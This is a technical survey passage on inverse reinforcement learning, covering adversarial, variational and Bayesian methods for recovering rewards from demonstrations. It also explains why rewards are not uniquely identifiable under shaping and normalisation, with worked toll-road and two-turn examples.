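The discriminator is thus a logistic regression with the policy's log-probabilities as a known correction. It learns the reward and also learns the intercept, −log Z, as an ordinary parameter.

To see why the intercept estimates Z, set the derivative of the classification loss with respect to log Z to zero. This gives E_p[D] + E_q[D] = 1. If μ is an equal mixture of demonstrations and samples, we can rewrite this condition as

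Z = E_μ[ p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) / (½ p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z + ½ q(τ)) ].

The right-hand side is an importance-sampling estimate with the demonstrations mixed in, as in guided cost learning, but it uses the current model rather than a Gaussian as the density of the demonstrations. For this value of Z, the gradient of the discriminator's loss with respect to the reward parameters equals the gradient of the estimated inverse reinforcement learning loss, if we treat the densities in the weights as constants. The generator's loss is log Z minus the sum of the policy's expected reward and entropy, apart from a constant, so training the generator matches the policy step of guided cost learning. The discriminator and generator have opposing objectives, which gives the same maximise-and-minimise structure that a lower bound on Z produced in the causal model.

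The proof shows that the network is exactly equivalent to a sampling algorithm, which approximates maximum likelihood. The intercept is a good estimate of Z only when the current model resembles the demonstrations. For example, with a random sampler and θ = 2, the true Z is 0.38, but the best intercept implies 0.29. If the discriminator also fits θ, it settles at 1.025 instead of 1.06. This gap disappears once the sampler matches the model's own distribution, because the gradient is then proportional to the difference in average tolls. It also disappears if the reward is flexible enough to fit the demonstrations perfectly, provided the sampler covers every route.

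If the sampler never pays two tolls, a discriminator assigns probability 1 to any two-toll trip being a demonstration, whatever the trip's reward. The reward of that route therefore stays undetermined instead of growing without limit.

Since we know the policy's probabilities, we could also fit the policy directly to the demonstrated actions, without adversarial training. The paper objects that a policy too simple to reproduce the demonstrator then has to spread some of its probability over behaviour that no demonstrator would show. Small mistakes also take it into unfamiliar states, where it makes larger ones. A reward function can be more flexible than a policy, and a policy trained on it concentrates on a few good kinds of behaviour, though with less variety.

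### One step at a time

The equivalence paper presents its algorithm without any experiments. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) ran what they believed was the first test, and the algorithm failed on every task except the simplest, balancing a pendulum. A discriminator trained on whole trajectories has few examples and many details to memorise, so it overfits and gives the policy little guidance.

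Their alternative, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), classifies single steps:

D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

The policy's reward for a step is the discriminator's log-odds, f(s, a) − log π(a | s), which doesn't contain Z. The sum over a trajectory is again the total reward plus entropy, with f as the reward. When the policy matches the demonstrator, D = ½ everywhere, so exp(f(s, a)) equals the demonstrator's probability of the action and already sums to one over actions.

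f is therefore the *advantage*, the soft value of an action minus the soft value of the state (with sums over actions instead of averages). The advantage includes what happens later, so it can differ a lot from the reward of the step. In the two-turn example, the reward is −0.22 for the left turn and −0.69 for the right. But the demonstrators turn left only 31% of the time, so f is −1.16 for left and −0.38 for right, the opposite order. If roadworks made both turns lead to the same street, 62% of drivers would turn left under the true reward, but a driver who maximised f plus entropy would still turn right 69% of the time.

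To separate the two, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward and a correction:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The function h can absorb the value of future states, leaving the immediate reward for g. They prove that g equals the true reward and h the soft value, each up to a constant, if training reaches its optimum and three conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, transitions must be deterministic, and all states must be linked. Two states count as linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

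Their main test of this idea used a simulated four-legged "ant". They learned a reward from an ant that ran normally, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Method | Score with two legs disabled |
|---|---|
| Trajectory discriminator, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| Policy copied from the normal ant (GAIL) | −58.8 |
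| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

GAIL, Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, yields no reward because its discriminator doesn't use the policy's probabilities. It did well with the normal ant but failed to move the damaged one forward. Only the policy trained on AIRL's reward learned to crawl, using the two remaining legs. This is good evidence that the reward captured something the copied policy did not, but the score was only 41% of that achieved with the true reward. Restricting the reward to states also lowers the score on some tasks. On an unmodified simulated running robot, AIRL scored 1,840 with a reward for states and actions and 892 with a state-only reward.

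Gleave and Toyer caution that many simulated episodes in such benchmarks end when the robot falls over, and that implementations often treat the time after the fall as having zero reward. A robot trained with a constant positive reward then learns to stay upright, and in one hopping task it appears competent even though nothing has been learned from the demonstrations. They recommend comparing algorithms on episodes of fixed length.

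### What an imperfect policy does to the reward

In AIRL, errors in the policy pass directly into the reward. Fu and colleagues show that the discriminator's gradient matches the inverse reinforcement learning gradient only when the policy is optimal for the current reward. We can work out the size of the error for a discriminator with unlimited data and flexibility. Let d_E(s) and d_π(s) be the shares of time that the demonstrator and the policy spend in state s. The best discriminator compares how often each produces the pair (s, a), which gives

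f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log [ d_E(s) / d_π(s) ],

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy. The second term is an error that disappears only when both visit each state equally often. In the two-turn example, 69% of demonstrators reach the ring road, compared with half of random drivers. Against a random policy, f is therefore too high by 0.32 on the ring road and too low by 0.47 in town. During training this error is useful, because it draws the policy towards the states that the demonstrator visits. If training stops early, the error remains in the reward.

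When transitions are random, the formula with g and h uses h(s′) for the next state that occurred, but the advantage requires an average over all possible next states. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate. Their derivation also starts from the exact posterior's formula for trajectories, although they describe the framework as causal. It assumes that an optimal policy reproduces this distribution, which is generally false when transitions are random. Policy training instead leads to the causal model's policy, and the proof doesn't establish that the rewards agree. Gleave and Toyer therefore restrict all their theorems about AIRL to deterministic environments.

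### Methods that replaced the adversarial loop

Adversarial methods remain in use, and there is now a better explanation of why they scale. Rawat and Rust describe a 2023 result that, with a logistic discriminator and enough data, adversarial estimation amounts to matching a set of averages between real and simulated behaviour, with the best possible weights on each. The discriminator in effect determines which features to match. But *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) lists instability and *mode collapse*, in which the policy reproduces only some of the demonstrated behaviours, as problems that AIRL inherits from adversarial networks. Estimating the partition function by random sampling avoids adversarial training but takes a lot of computation when actions have many dimensions.

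Some methods still alternate between policy and reward updates but do not use a discriminator. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng and Garcia (2022) follow each policy improvement with one stochastic gradient step on the likelihood. They prove that this converges at a known rate to a stationary point, which may not be the global maximum. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) gives guarantees for the recovered reward itself without requiring known dynamics. However, its algorithm must re-estimate the value of every state and action at each step, which may be impossible for a robot arm, and the guarantee holds only on average across runs.

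A more radical approach learns the policy first and computes the reward afterwards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts by predicting the demonstrator's actions, which is an ordinary classification problem. Many rewards are consistent with the resulting probabilities, so we need an extra assumption, for example that one "anchor" action a₀ has zero reward in every state. In the causal model, with sums over actions, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), so the assumption implies

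V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a₀].

This is a standard equation for the value of a fixed policy, and we can solve it by regression. The reward of any other action is then

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s, a].

For the ten toll trips, with the free route as the anchor, V = −log 0.7 = 0.36 and the one-toll route has a reward of log 0.2 + 0.36 = −1.25, the same value we found by maximum likelihood. The method does not require Z for whole trajectories, an adversary or repeated policy training. It estimates the expectations over next states by regression on recorded transitions, so it also works in random environments. The paper bounds the reward error with separate terms for the classification and the regressions, and its method recovers rewards better than DeepPQR, an earlier method of the same type. However, the method has to assume an anchor, and if the anchor is wrong,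 the reward will be wrong however much data we have.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also recovers the reward only in its last stage. In maze navigation and simulated kitchen tasks, policies trained on its rewards did best or nearly best in most settings. For two harder tasks, pushing an object and turning a pen in a robot hand, the paper tests only whether the reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. This test is weaker because a policy in training can find trajectories unlike either kind.

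*IR³* (2026), which applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models, retrains a policy on the recovered reward for the same reason: two rewards can agree on average but differ in the regions that most influence training. Guided cost learning's reward for the pouring task would have failed a retraining test. In *IR³*'s experiments, the retrained models kept 96–99% of the improvement from the original training, as measured by the true reward.

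## How can a variational method infer a distribution over rewards?

Every method so far returns a single reward function, even when the data leave it very uncertain. For the driver who dislikes tolls, ten trips gave a best estimate of θ ≈ 1.06, but any value from 0.1 to 2.0 was plausible. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning expresses this uncertainty as a probability distribution over rewards. It starts with a *prior* p(φ), which describes how plausible each reward is before we see any data. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior after we see a set of demonstrations D:

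p(φ | D) = p(D | φ) p(φ) / p(D).

A robot can use this distribution to avoid actions that would be very bad under some plausible reward and to request new demonstrations where the reward is most uncertain.

### Two distributions to approximate

In the causal model, the approximating distribution q was a distribution over trajectories for one fixed reward, and it gave a lower bound on log Z(φ). In Bayesian reward learning, q is a distribution over rewards for one fixed set of demonstrations. The same inequality gives a different bound:

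log p(D) = log E_q[ p(D | φ) p(φ) / q(φ) ] ≥ E_q[log p(D | φ)] − KL(q(φ) ‖ p(φ)).

The first term on the right, the data term, favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and the second penalises departures from the prior. The two sides differ by the divergence from q to the true posterior, so raising the bound brings q closer to the posterior. The right-hand side is usually called the evidence lower bound because p(D) is often called the *evidence*.

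For N complete demonstrations, the data term of the labelled model is

E_q[log p(D | φ)] = Σ_i log p0(τ_i) + E_q[ Σ_i R_φ(τ_i) − N log Z(φ) ].

We still need Z, but now for every reward to which q gives substantial probability, instead of just one. Leaving it out brings back the degenerate fit. Suppose the prior for θ is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without Z, the ten trips would give a posterior with mean −4, which describes a driver who strongly prefers paying tolls.

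Z(φ) and p(D) are both marginal likelihoods, so they are easy to confuse.

| | Z(φ) | p(D) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of | All labels being 1 | The recorded trips, given those labels |
| Average over | Trajectories | Rewards |
| Depends on | The reward | The prior and the recorded trips |
| Toll example | 0.489 at θ = 1.06 | 0.000084 |

With Z included, numerical integration gives a posterior for θ with mean 0.92 and standard deviation 0.43. The probability that the driver likes tolls is about 1%. The log evidence is −9.382. If q is a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the data term is −8.534 and the divergence from the prior is 0.852. The bound is therefore −9.387, about 0.005 below the log evidence.

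As before, we can't simply replace log Z with its own lower bound, because the total may then exceed log p(D).

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015), Jin, Damianou and colleagues keep the normalisation intact. Their data term sums Q − V over the recorded steps, where Q and V are soft values. With deterministic transitions and no discounting, this sum equals R(τ) minus the log of the usual partition function. Their prior is a Gaussian process, which assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards. A second Gaussian process learns which combinations of features count as similar.

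They tested the method on a grid of red and blue cells. A cell has a reward of +1 if four of the nine cells in the block around it are blue, −1 if five are, and 0 otherwise, so nearly identical blocks can have opposite rewards. With 128 demonstrations, the method recovered the reward map more accurately than four others. It also did much better on new grids than a single Gaussian process. However, the method approximates the layer that produces the reward with a single point, so its output is one reward rather than a distribution. A single point has an entropy of minus infinity, and the published bound omits that term, so it isn't strictly a lower bound on the evidence.

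### A reward node between the action and the label

In Levine's graph, the reward is a formula inside the probability of the label. Gui and Doshi (2023), in *A Novel Variational Lower Bound For Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make it a node r_t. Arrows run from the state and action to r_t, and from r_t to O_t. The same action in the same state can therefore have different rewards on different occasions, and the label depends on the state and action only through the reward:

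p(O_t | s_t, a_t) = ∫ p(O_t | r_t) p(r_t | s_t, a_t) dr_t.

The joint probability of a trajectory, its rewards and its labels is

p(s_1) Π_t p(a_t) p(r_t | s_t, a_t) p(O_t | r_t) p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

Gui and Doshi sum over the rewards and labels, introduce an approximating distribution q(O_t | r_t) and apply the usual inequality:

log p(τ) ≥ log p(s_1) + Σ_t [ log p(a_t) + log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) − KL( q(O_t | r_t) ‖ p(O_t | s_t, a_t) ) ].

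Only the divergence involves the reward, so optimising the bound over rewards is equivalent to optimising this divergence (the paper's Theorem 1). Here q is a distribution over labels, not over trajectories or reward functions. The method has no prior over φ and produces no posterior, although its reward network can output a spread of values for each state and action.

The left-hand side of the bound doesn't depend on the reward, although the paper describes the result as a lower bound on the likelihood of the reward model given the expert's trajectories. Summing over both values of each label again leaves only the trajectory's probability before conditioning. If actions are uniformly random before conditioning, log p(D) for the ten toll trips is −10.99 at every θ, and the bound can't exceed that. The maximum entropy model reaches −8.07 on the same trips.

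Gui and Doshi sum over the labels instead of conditioning on all of them being 1, so the normalisation over trajectories, Z, no longer appears.

Information about the demonstrator has to enter some other way, and it enters through a classifier. The classifier estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert rather than the learner, and Gui and Doshi use this estimate as p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t). For q, they first consider a probability proportional to exp(r_t), but a good trajectory can include steps with low immediate rewards. They therefore use an advantage:

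q(O_t = 1 | r_t) = σ( r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability, and V is the value function of the learner's policy. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the learner's policy and add its trajectories to a buffer.
2. Train the classifier to distinguish expert steps from steps in the buffer.
3. Update the reward so that q moves closer to the classifier's probabilities.
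4. Improve the learner's policy using the new reward.

Theorem 2 gives a reason to use a single reward value in q. Replacing a random reward with its mean changes the label's probability by at most M·Var(r_t), where M bounds the curvature of that probability as a function of reward. But the proof assumes that p and q are the same function of reward, which is no longer true once a classifier replaces p. The final objective also adds λ·Var(r_t). Since the algorithm maximises this objective, a positive λ would encourage variance and loosen the theorem's bound, so the sign is presumably a mistake.

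In the toll example, if each route has its own reward and the learner still chooses at random, the best classifier's log-odds for zero, one and two tolls are 0.74, −0.51 and −1.20. The second and third are 1.25 and 1.95 below the first, exactly as in the maximum entropy fit. The log-odds in this one-step problem equal R − log Z, so the classifier's output again depends on Z. But once the learner copies the driver, the classifier can't distinguish them. The log-odds are then zero for every route, and the best-fitting reward is the same for all of them. Old trajectories in the buffer delay this problem but don't solve it. AIRL avoids it by including the policy's probabilities in its discriminator.

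Gui and Doshi compared their method with several others on simulated control tasks. They ran each method with five random seeds, kept the model with the highest true return for each seed and tested it on 50 episodes. In a second experiment, the demonstrations came from weaker policies with noisy actions. The table gives average true returns.

| Task | Gui and Doshi | Best alternative | Expert | Gui and Doshi, noisy data | Best alternative, noisy data | Noisy expert |
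|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 268 | 256 | 267 | 238 | 239 | 241 |
| Hopper | 3,588 | 3,524 | 3,606 | 2,786 | 2,644 | 2,410 |
| Walker2d | 4,780 | 4,720 | 4,836 | 3,695 | 3,613 | 3,874 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,678 | 9,619 | 9,715 | 3,376 | 3,202 | 2,949 |
| Ant | 5,422 | 5,321 | 5,547 | 5,125 | 4,739 | 4,588 |

With good demonstrations, the method beats the best alternative by 0.6% to 4.9%. With noisy ones, it beats the demonstrator on three of the five tasks, by 12% to 16%. IQ-Learn, an earlier method that learns action values without a separate reward model, also beats the noisy demonstrator on those three tasks, so the paper's conclusion that earlier methods fail to generalise from noisy data is too strong.

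The differences are larger on three simulated care tasks. When a robot had to feed a person, the method scored 88, compared with −30 for the best alternative and 118 for the expert. It was also the only method with a positive average score on washing an arm and scratching an itch, though it scored far below the expert on both.

These results are good evidence that the algorithm trains effective policies but weak evidence about the reward, because Gui and Doshi didn't train a new policy on the finished reward. Choosing the best model by its true return also requires the true reward, which a real user of inverse reinforcement learning would not know. Gui and Doshi acknowledge that they haven't shown how tight the bound is or that the algorithm converges to the optimum.

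### Normalising over actions

Two other methods do produce a posterior over rewards, but they avoid Z by using a different likelihood. They model each recorded action separately:

p(a | s, φ) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_{a′} exp(βQ(s, a′)).

Here Q is an ordinary expected return, not a soft value, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses better actions. The sum covers only the actions available in one state, so it is easy to compute when there are few actions. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) acknowledge in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this model is outside the maximum entropy framework. In the two-turn example, if β = 1 and Q is the value of the best continuation, the driver turns left with probability 35%, compared with 31% in the labelled model.

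The remaining difficulty is the forward problem of finding Q for each candidate reward, which normally means solving a reinforcement learning problem. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the traditional method of sampling from a posterior, may require solving thousands of these problems.

Chan and van der Schaar's method, AVRIL, avoids this by training two networks at the same time. One outputs a mean and variance for each reward, which define q. The other outputs a single set of action values. For each recorded step, with next state s′ and next action a′, AVRIL maximises the sum of three terms:

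log p(a | s) − KL( q(R(s, a)) ‖ p(R(s, a)) ) + λ log q( Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) ).

The first term fits the recorded actions, and training on it alone would amount to imitating the demonstrator. The second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The third links the networks by making the reward implied by Q probable under q.

This sum isn't a lower bound on the evidence, because its first term uses one Q instead of averaging over the rewards in q. This affects the uncertainty in q. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and variance 1 and the implied reward is 0, the best variance for q is 1 − λ, whether the state and action appear once or a hundred times in the record, because repetition multiplies the second and third terms equally. The width of this "posterior" therefore reflects our choice of λ rather than the amount of data.

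AVRIL needs only recorded data, so it suits medicine, where testing a half-trained policy on patients would be unethical. Chan and van der Schaar used intensive-care records to predict when doctors put patients on a ventilator. AVRIL scored 0.917 and the best alternative 0.920 on a measure of how well a method ranks ventilated patients above others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A new policy trained on AVRIL's reward scored 0.904, so the reward retained most of the useful information. The learned reward for ventilation rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. But these records contain no true reward, so they can't be used to check whether AVRIL's uncertainty is right.

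Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, place the distribution on the optimal action values instead. Their q is Gaussian and includes correlations between actions and states. Rewards then follow from the Bellman equation in reverse:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) ].

This takes only one step and avoids the forward problem. But the maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, so Bajgar and colleagues approximate it by combining the actions one at a time, replacing each result with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

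They then maximise

Σ log E_q[ p(a | s, Q) ] − KL( q(R) ‖ p(R) ),

where the sum runs over recorded actions. The data term takes the logarithm of an average, whereas the evidence lower bound takes the average of a logarithm. The first is never smaller than the second, so the objective can exceed log p(D), and Bajgar and colleagues describe it only as similar to the evidence lower bound.

For the ten toll trips, this kind of objective scores the normal distribution that matches the true posterior at −8.98, above the true log evidence of −9.38. Maximising it gives a standard deviation of about 0.85 for θ, twice the correct value. With many more trips in the same proportions, the true posterior would shrink towards a single value, but the objective's solution would keep a standard deviation of about 0.8 because that spread reproduces the observed shares almost exactly. So in principle, varied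 behaviour can make the method overestimate uncertainty about the reward.

This problem hardly shows up in the main test, which used 100 random grid worlds with 64 cells each. Bajgar and colleagues gave every method five demonstrations of at most five steps, so few cells appeared often. They used a recent MCMC method as the reference for the true posterior. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

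| | MCMC | Q-based method | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the MCMC posterior | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Return of policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

The Q-based method's intervals are about as wide as they should be, while AVRIL's are far too narrow. The comparison was fairly generous to AVRIL, since Bajgar and colleagues adapted it to use the known dynamics and tuned λ to bring it as close as possible to the MCMC posterior. They also found that AVRIL's posterior reverts to the prior when λ is too small and collapses to a point when λ is too large, which agrees with the formula 1 − λ. But the Q-based method used the demonstrator's true β, which is normally unknown.

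A good posterior should also help a cautious planner. Bajgar and colleagues trained policies to maximise the average return over the worst 10% of plausible rewards, and scored them using the MCMC posterior. With the Q-based method, the cautious policy scored 49.7, hardly better than the ordinary policy's 49.0. With MCMC, the cautious policy scored 62.1 and the ordinary one 59.9. The Q-based method thus seems to describe typical rewards better than extreme ones.

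The variational method's main advantage over MCMC is that it scales to larger problems. Learning from screen images, it scored 19.7 in Pong, compared with 20.0 for IQ-Learn, and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 740. It therefore adds an estimate of uncertainty with little loss in performance, though these games have no reference posterior to check that estimate against. For continuous states and images, the method also needs a weight on the divergence from the prior, so the width of the posterior is again partly a matter of choice.

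The uncertainty is useful for choosing new demonstrations. In the grid worlds, Bajgar and colleagues let each method choose up to 30 starting positions for expert demonstrations. The Q-based method learned almost as quickly as MCMC, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten demonstrations. In LunarLander, choosing positions this way was much better than choosing them at random.

### When the reward itself is random

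A posterior describes uncertainty about a fixed reward. But the reward itself may vary, as when the same restaurant serves a good meal one day and a bad one the next. More data should reveal this variation, not make it disappear. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to learn it from demonstrations. They look for a reward distribution under which the expert's total reward is at least as likely as the learner's to exceed any given threshold. Their measure of how far a reward falls short is

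L(r) = ∫ max( 0, F_E(z) − F_π(z) ) dz,

where F_E(z) and F_π(z) are the probabilities that the expert and the learner earn at most z. They set p(D | r) proportional to exp(−L(r)) and use this in the bound with a data term and a divergence from the prior.

This likelihood differs from the maximum entropy one, R(τ) − log Z, and lacks a normalising constant. Wu and colleagues leave the constant out of their objective, noting that it is typically intractable. But the constant can depend on the reward, so omitting it matters, as it did with Z. Suppose every state and action has the same reward distribution, the prior. For trajectories of equal length, the expert and the learner have the same distribution of total reward. L and the divergence from the prior are both zero, their lowest possible value, even though the method has learned nothing. Its useful results must therefore come from other solutions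 that the alternating updates reach. The paper's convergence theorem allows this, since it guarantees only a stationary point.

The results are still encouraging. In a small grid world, one goal had a reliable reward and the other a variable one, and a risk-averse agent chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The method located both goals and identified which one was variable, while a Bayesian method that compared only average returns missed the variation. In simulated robot tasks with rare, large penalties, the method performed nearly as well as the expert. On Hopper, for example, it scored 886, compared with 892 for the expert and 346 for a policy that copied the expert's actions.

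Wu and colleagues also applied the method to 159 recordings of freely moving mice that included measurements of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to reward. The average rewards inferred from the animals' movements alone had a modest correlation, about 0.3, with average dopamine levels. An asymmetric reward distribution matched the dopamine measurements better than a symmetric one.

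## What do the fitted probabilities say about the demonstrator's reward?

In the labelled model, a reward of −0.22 means that a step is labelled "optimal" 80% of the time. In demonstrations, every label equals 1, and very different label probabilities can fit the data equally well, so a fitted reward can't be read as an estimate of how often such steps are optimal. More demonstrations don't resolve this, and neither does a posterior over rewards, because the prior alone determines the relative probabilities of rewards that fit equally well.

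### Raising or lowering every reward

If all trajectories have T steps, adding a constant c to every reward does not change the predictions. It multiplies both exp(R(τ)) and Z by exp(cT), which cancels when we divide one by the other, as in the two-turn example.

| Rewards | Both labels, best route | Z | Share taking best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.255 | 44% |
| Lower by 0.69 per step | 0.11 | 0.064 | 44% |

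The constant doesn't cancel when trajectories vary in length. For example, a driver at a fork might choose between a one-step road, labelled with probability 0.4, and a two-step road, with each step labelled with probability 0.8.

| Rewards | Direct road | Longer road | Share taking direct road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.40 | 0.64 | 38% |
| Lower by 0.69 per step | 0.20 | 0.16 | 56% |

Trips of different lengths therefore carry some information about the level of the reward, but only under the convention that no reward is counted after arrival. If we pad the shorter trips with waiting steps, as before, the information disappears.

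### Moving reward between steps

The data also can't tell us when the demonstrator receives a reward. Let Φ be any function of the state that is zero at the end of the trip, and replace the reward by

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s).

This change is called *potential shaping*. In the causal model, every soft value V(s) becomes V(s) − Φ(s). Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

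Q̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) + E[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Every action in a state loses the same amount, so the policy doesn't change. In the two-turn example, setting Φ = −0.69 in town and zero elsewhere halves the label probability of the left turn and doubles that of each street that follows it.

| Rewards | Left turn | High street | Back streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
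| Shaped | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The products are still 0.24 and 0.08. The right turn keeps its label probability of 0.5, so the left turn looks better than the right one under the original rewards and worse under the shaped ones. We couldn't determine from any record of drivers' routes which ranking is correct.

The change is larger when transitions are random. At the drawbridge, we can set Φ = −4.61 for a raised bridge and zero elsewhere. A raised bridge then has a reward of 0, which raises the probability of its label from 1% to 100%, and driving to the bridge has a reward of −2.30. The causal model still predicts the bridge on 16.7% of mornings. The exact posterior model's prediction falls from 50.2% to 16.7%, because that model treats a gamble differently from a certain loss with the same average.

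*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that problems of fixed length have no other ambiguity, except in the rewards for situations that never occur. The potential may change from step to step, so adding a constant to the reward is a special case in which the potential is proportional to the number of steps left. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* points out that the fitting objective has the same value for all of these rewards, so maximising it does not favour any one of them.

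One of the equivalent rewards is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses it in place of the unknown reward. If soft values are defined with sums over actions, they are then all zero, and exp(r) is the frequency of the action. The left turn's "probability of being optimal" becomes 31% because 31% of demonstrators turn left.

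The logarithm of the policy is a useful stand-in for the reward because shaping changes every policy's expected return from a given start by the same amount. The differences between policies' expected returns therefore don't change, as long as the dynamics stay the same. For example, the best route's return is 1.73 higher than that of the back streets under both the original rewards and the logarithm of the policy.

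### Choosing one reward from many

To report a single reward, we need an extra condition, called a *normalisation*. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the common ones in a single form:

Σ_a μ(a | s) r(s, a) = g(s).

We choose the weights μ and the value g for every state. With g = 0, putting all the weight on one action gives the anchor-action rule, and equal weights make the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the table, the anchors are the left turn, the high street and the first exit. All four rewards predict the same behaviour on the original roads. The last column gives the share of drivers who would turn left if roadworks made both turns lead to the same street.

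| Choice of reward | exp(r), left | exp(r), right | Left turns after roadworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.80 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Logarithm of the policy | 0.31 | 0.69 | 31% |
| Anchor actions | 1.00 | 1.88 | 35% |
| Rewards sum to zero | 0.64 | 1.56 | 29% |

Two of the normalisations give values of exp(r) above 1, which can't be probabilities until we subtract a constant.

Kang calls the anchor assumption a normalisation, not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". The choice of anchor doesn't matter for describing behaviour in the original environment, where any anchor can fit any policy, but it does affect predictions for a new environment, as the last column shows. An anchor is most credible when we know its reward from elsewhere. In Kang's example, a manager decides when to replace a bus engine, and the price of a new engine is known. Rawat and Rust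 describe a study of serialised fiction readers that sets the reward of giving up the story to zero.

Some predictions don't need a normalisation. If the high street closes but every remaining turn leads where it did before, then with sums over actions, all four rewards in the table predict that 10% of drivers will turn left. Shaping doesn't affect the choice among the remaining routes because the dynamics are the same. The roadworks are different because they change where a turn leads. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, with entropy regularisation, a reward carries over to all nearby dynamics only if we have recovered it up to a constant.

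One way to do that is to observe the same demonstrator in different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that agents with the same reward but suitably different dynamics or discount rates reveal it up to a constant. Suppose we also observe the commuter in a season when the drawbridge is down 90% of the time, and the share of bridge trips rises from 16.7% to 55.8%. Relative to a reward of −0.69 for the ring road, the two shares imply average bridge rewards of −2.30 and −0.46. If x is the reward for a lowered bridge and y for a raised one, then

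0.5x + 0.5y = −2.30 and 0.9x + 0.1y = −0.46,

which gives x = 0 and y = −4.61. This works only if the commuter's preferences, and knowledge of the odds, are what we assume in both seasons.

We can also restrict the form of the reward. *Learning true objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) shows how known reward features can make a reward easier to identify. For instance, if we know that a driver's reward is −θ times the number of tolls, shaping can't move part of it onto a toll-free road. Like a normalisation, this restriction rules out some rewards that would fit equally well, and the true reward may be one of them.

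Hao and colleagues study what happens after this choice, when we use the reward in a new environment. Estimating the reward first and then planning with it passes errors in the estimate directly into the plan. They show that solving both problems together removes the first-order effect of errors in the original environment's Bellman equation. But this can't correct a bad normalisation, because both methods target the same normalised reward.

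### When a linearly solvable problem has a unique cost

Dvijotham and Todorov say that in an LMDP with known passive dynamics p and costs that depend only on the state, the demonstrator's policy determines the cost uniquely. The optimal probability of moving to s′ is proportional to p(s′ | s) z(s′), so dividing the observed frequencies by p gives the relative desirability z of the next states. If 80% of drivers turn left at a fork where the passive dynamics are even, left is four times as desirable as right, so its cost-to-go is lower by log 4, or 1.39. Once we know z for all states, the linear equation gives the costs, as before.

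Shaping is usually impossible here, because it would make a state's reward depend on where the agent goes next. It is possible only if, for each state, the potential is the same at every state the agent could move to next. If each road in the two-turn example is a state, we can still make the road into town less likely to be labeled optimal and the two streets beyond it more likely, as before, while each reward depends only on the state.

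Uniqueness therefore also requires the states to be linked, in the sense used earlier for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. The states of an open grid are linked because the neighbourhoods of nearby cells overlap. Each state's cost-to-go is then determined up to a constant shared by all states, and a known cost at the destination fixes that constant.

The result also depends on knowing the passive dynamics p. *Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Solvable MDP* (Kohjima, Matsubayashi and Sawada, 2017) addresses learning the costs and the passive dynamics together, in which case the cost is no longer unique. The 80% of drivers who turn left may prefer that road, or the passive dynamics may take 80% of drivers that way even if they have no preference. The second explanation, with all costs zero, fits just as well.

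Kohjima and colleagues use a Bayesian method to choose between such explanations, and test it on synthetic data and data from real cars. Because the explanations have equal likelihood, the prior determines the choice. Comparing two drivers is more reliable if they share passive dynamics. The unknown p cancels from the ratio of their transition probabilities, so we can learn which next states one driver finds relatively more desirable than the other does, even if we can't learn either driver's costs.

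### Labels for steps that were not optimal

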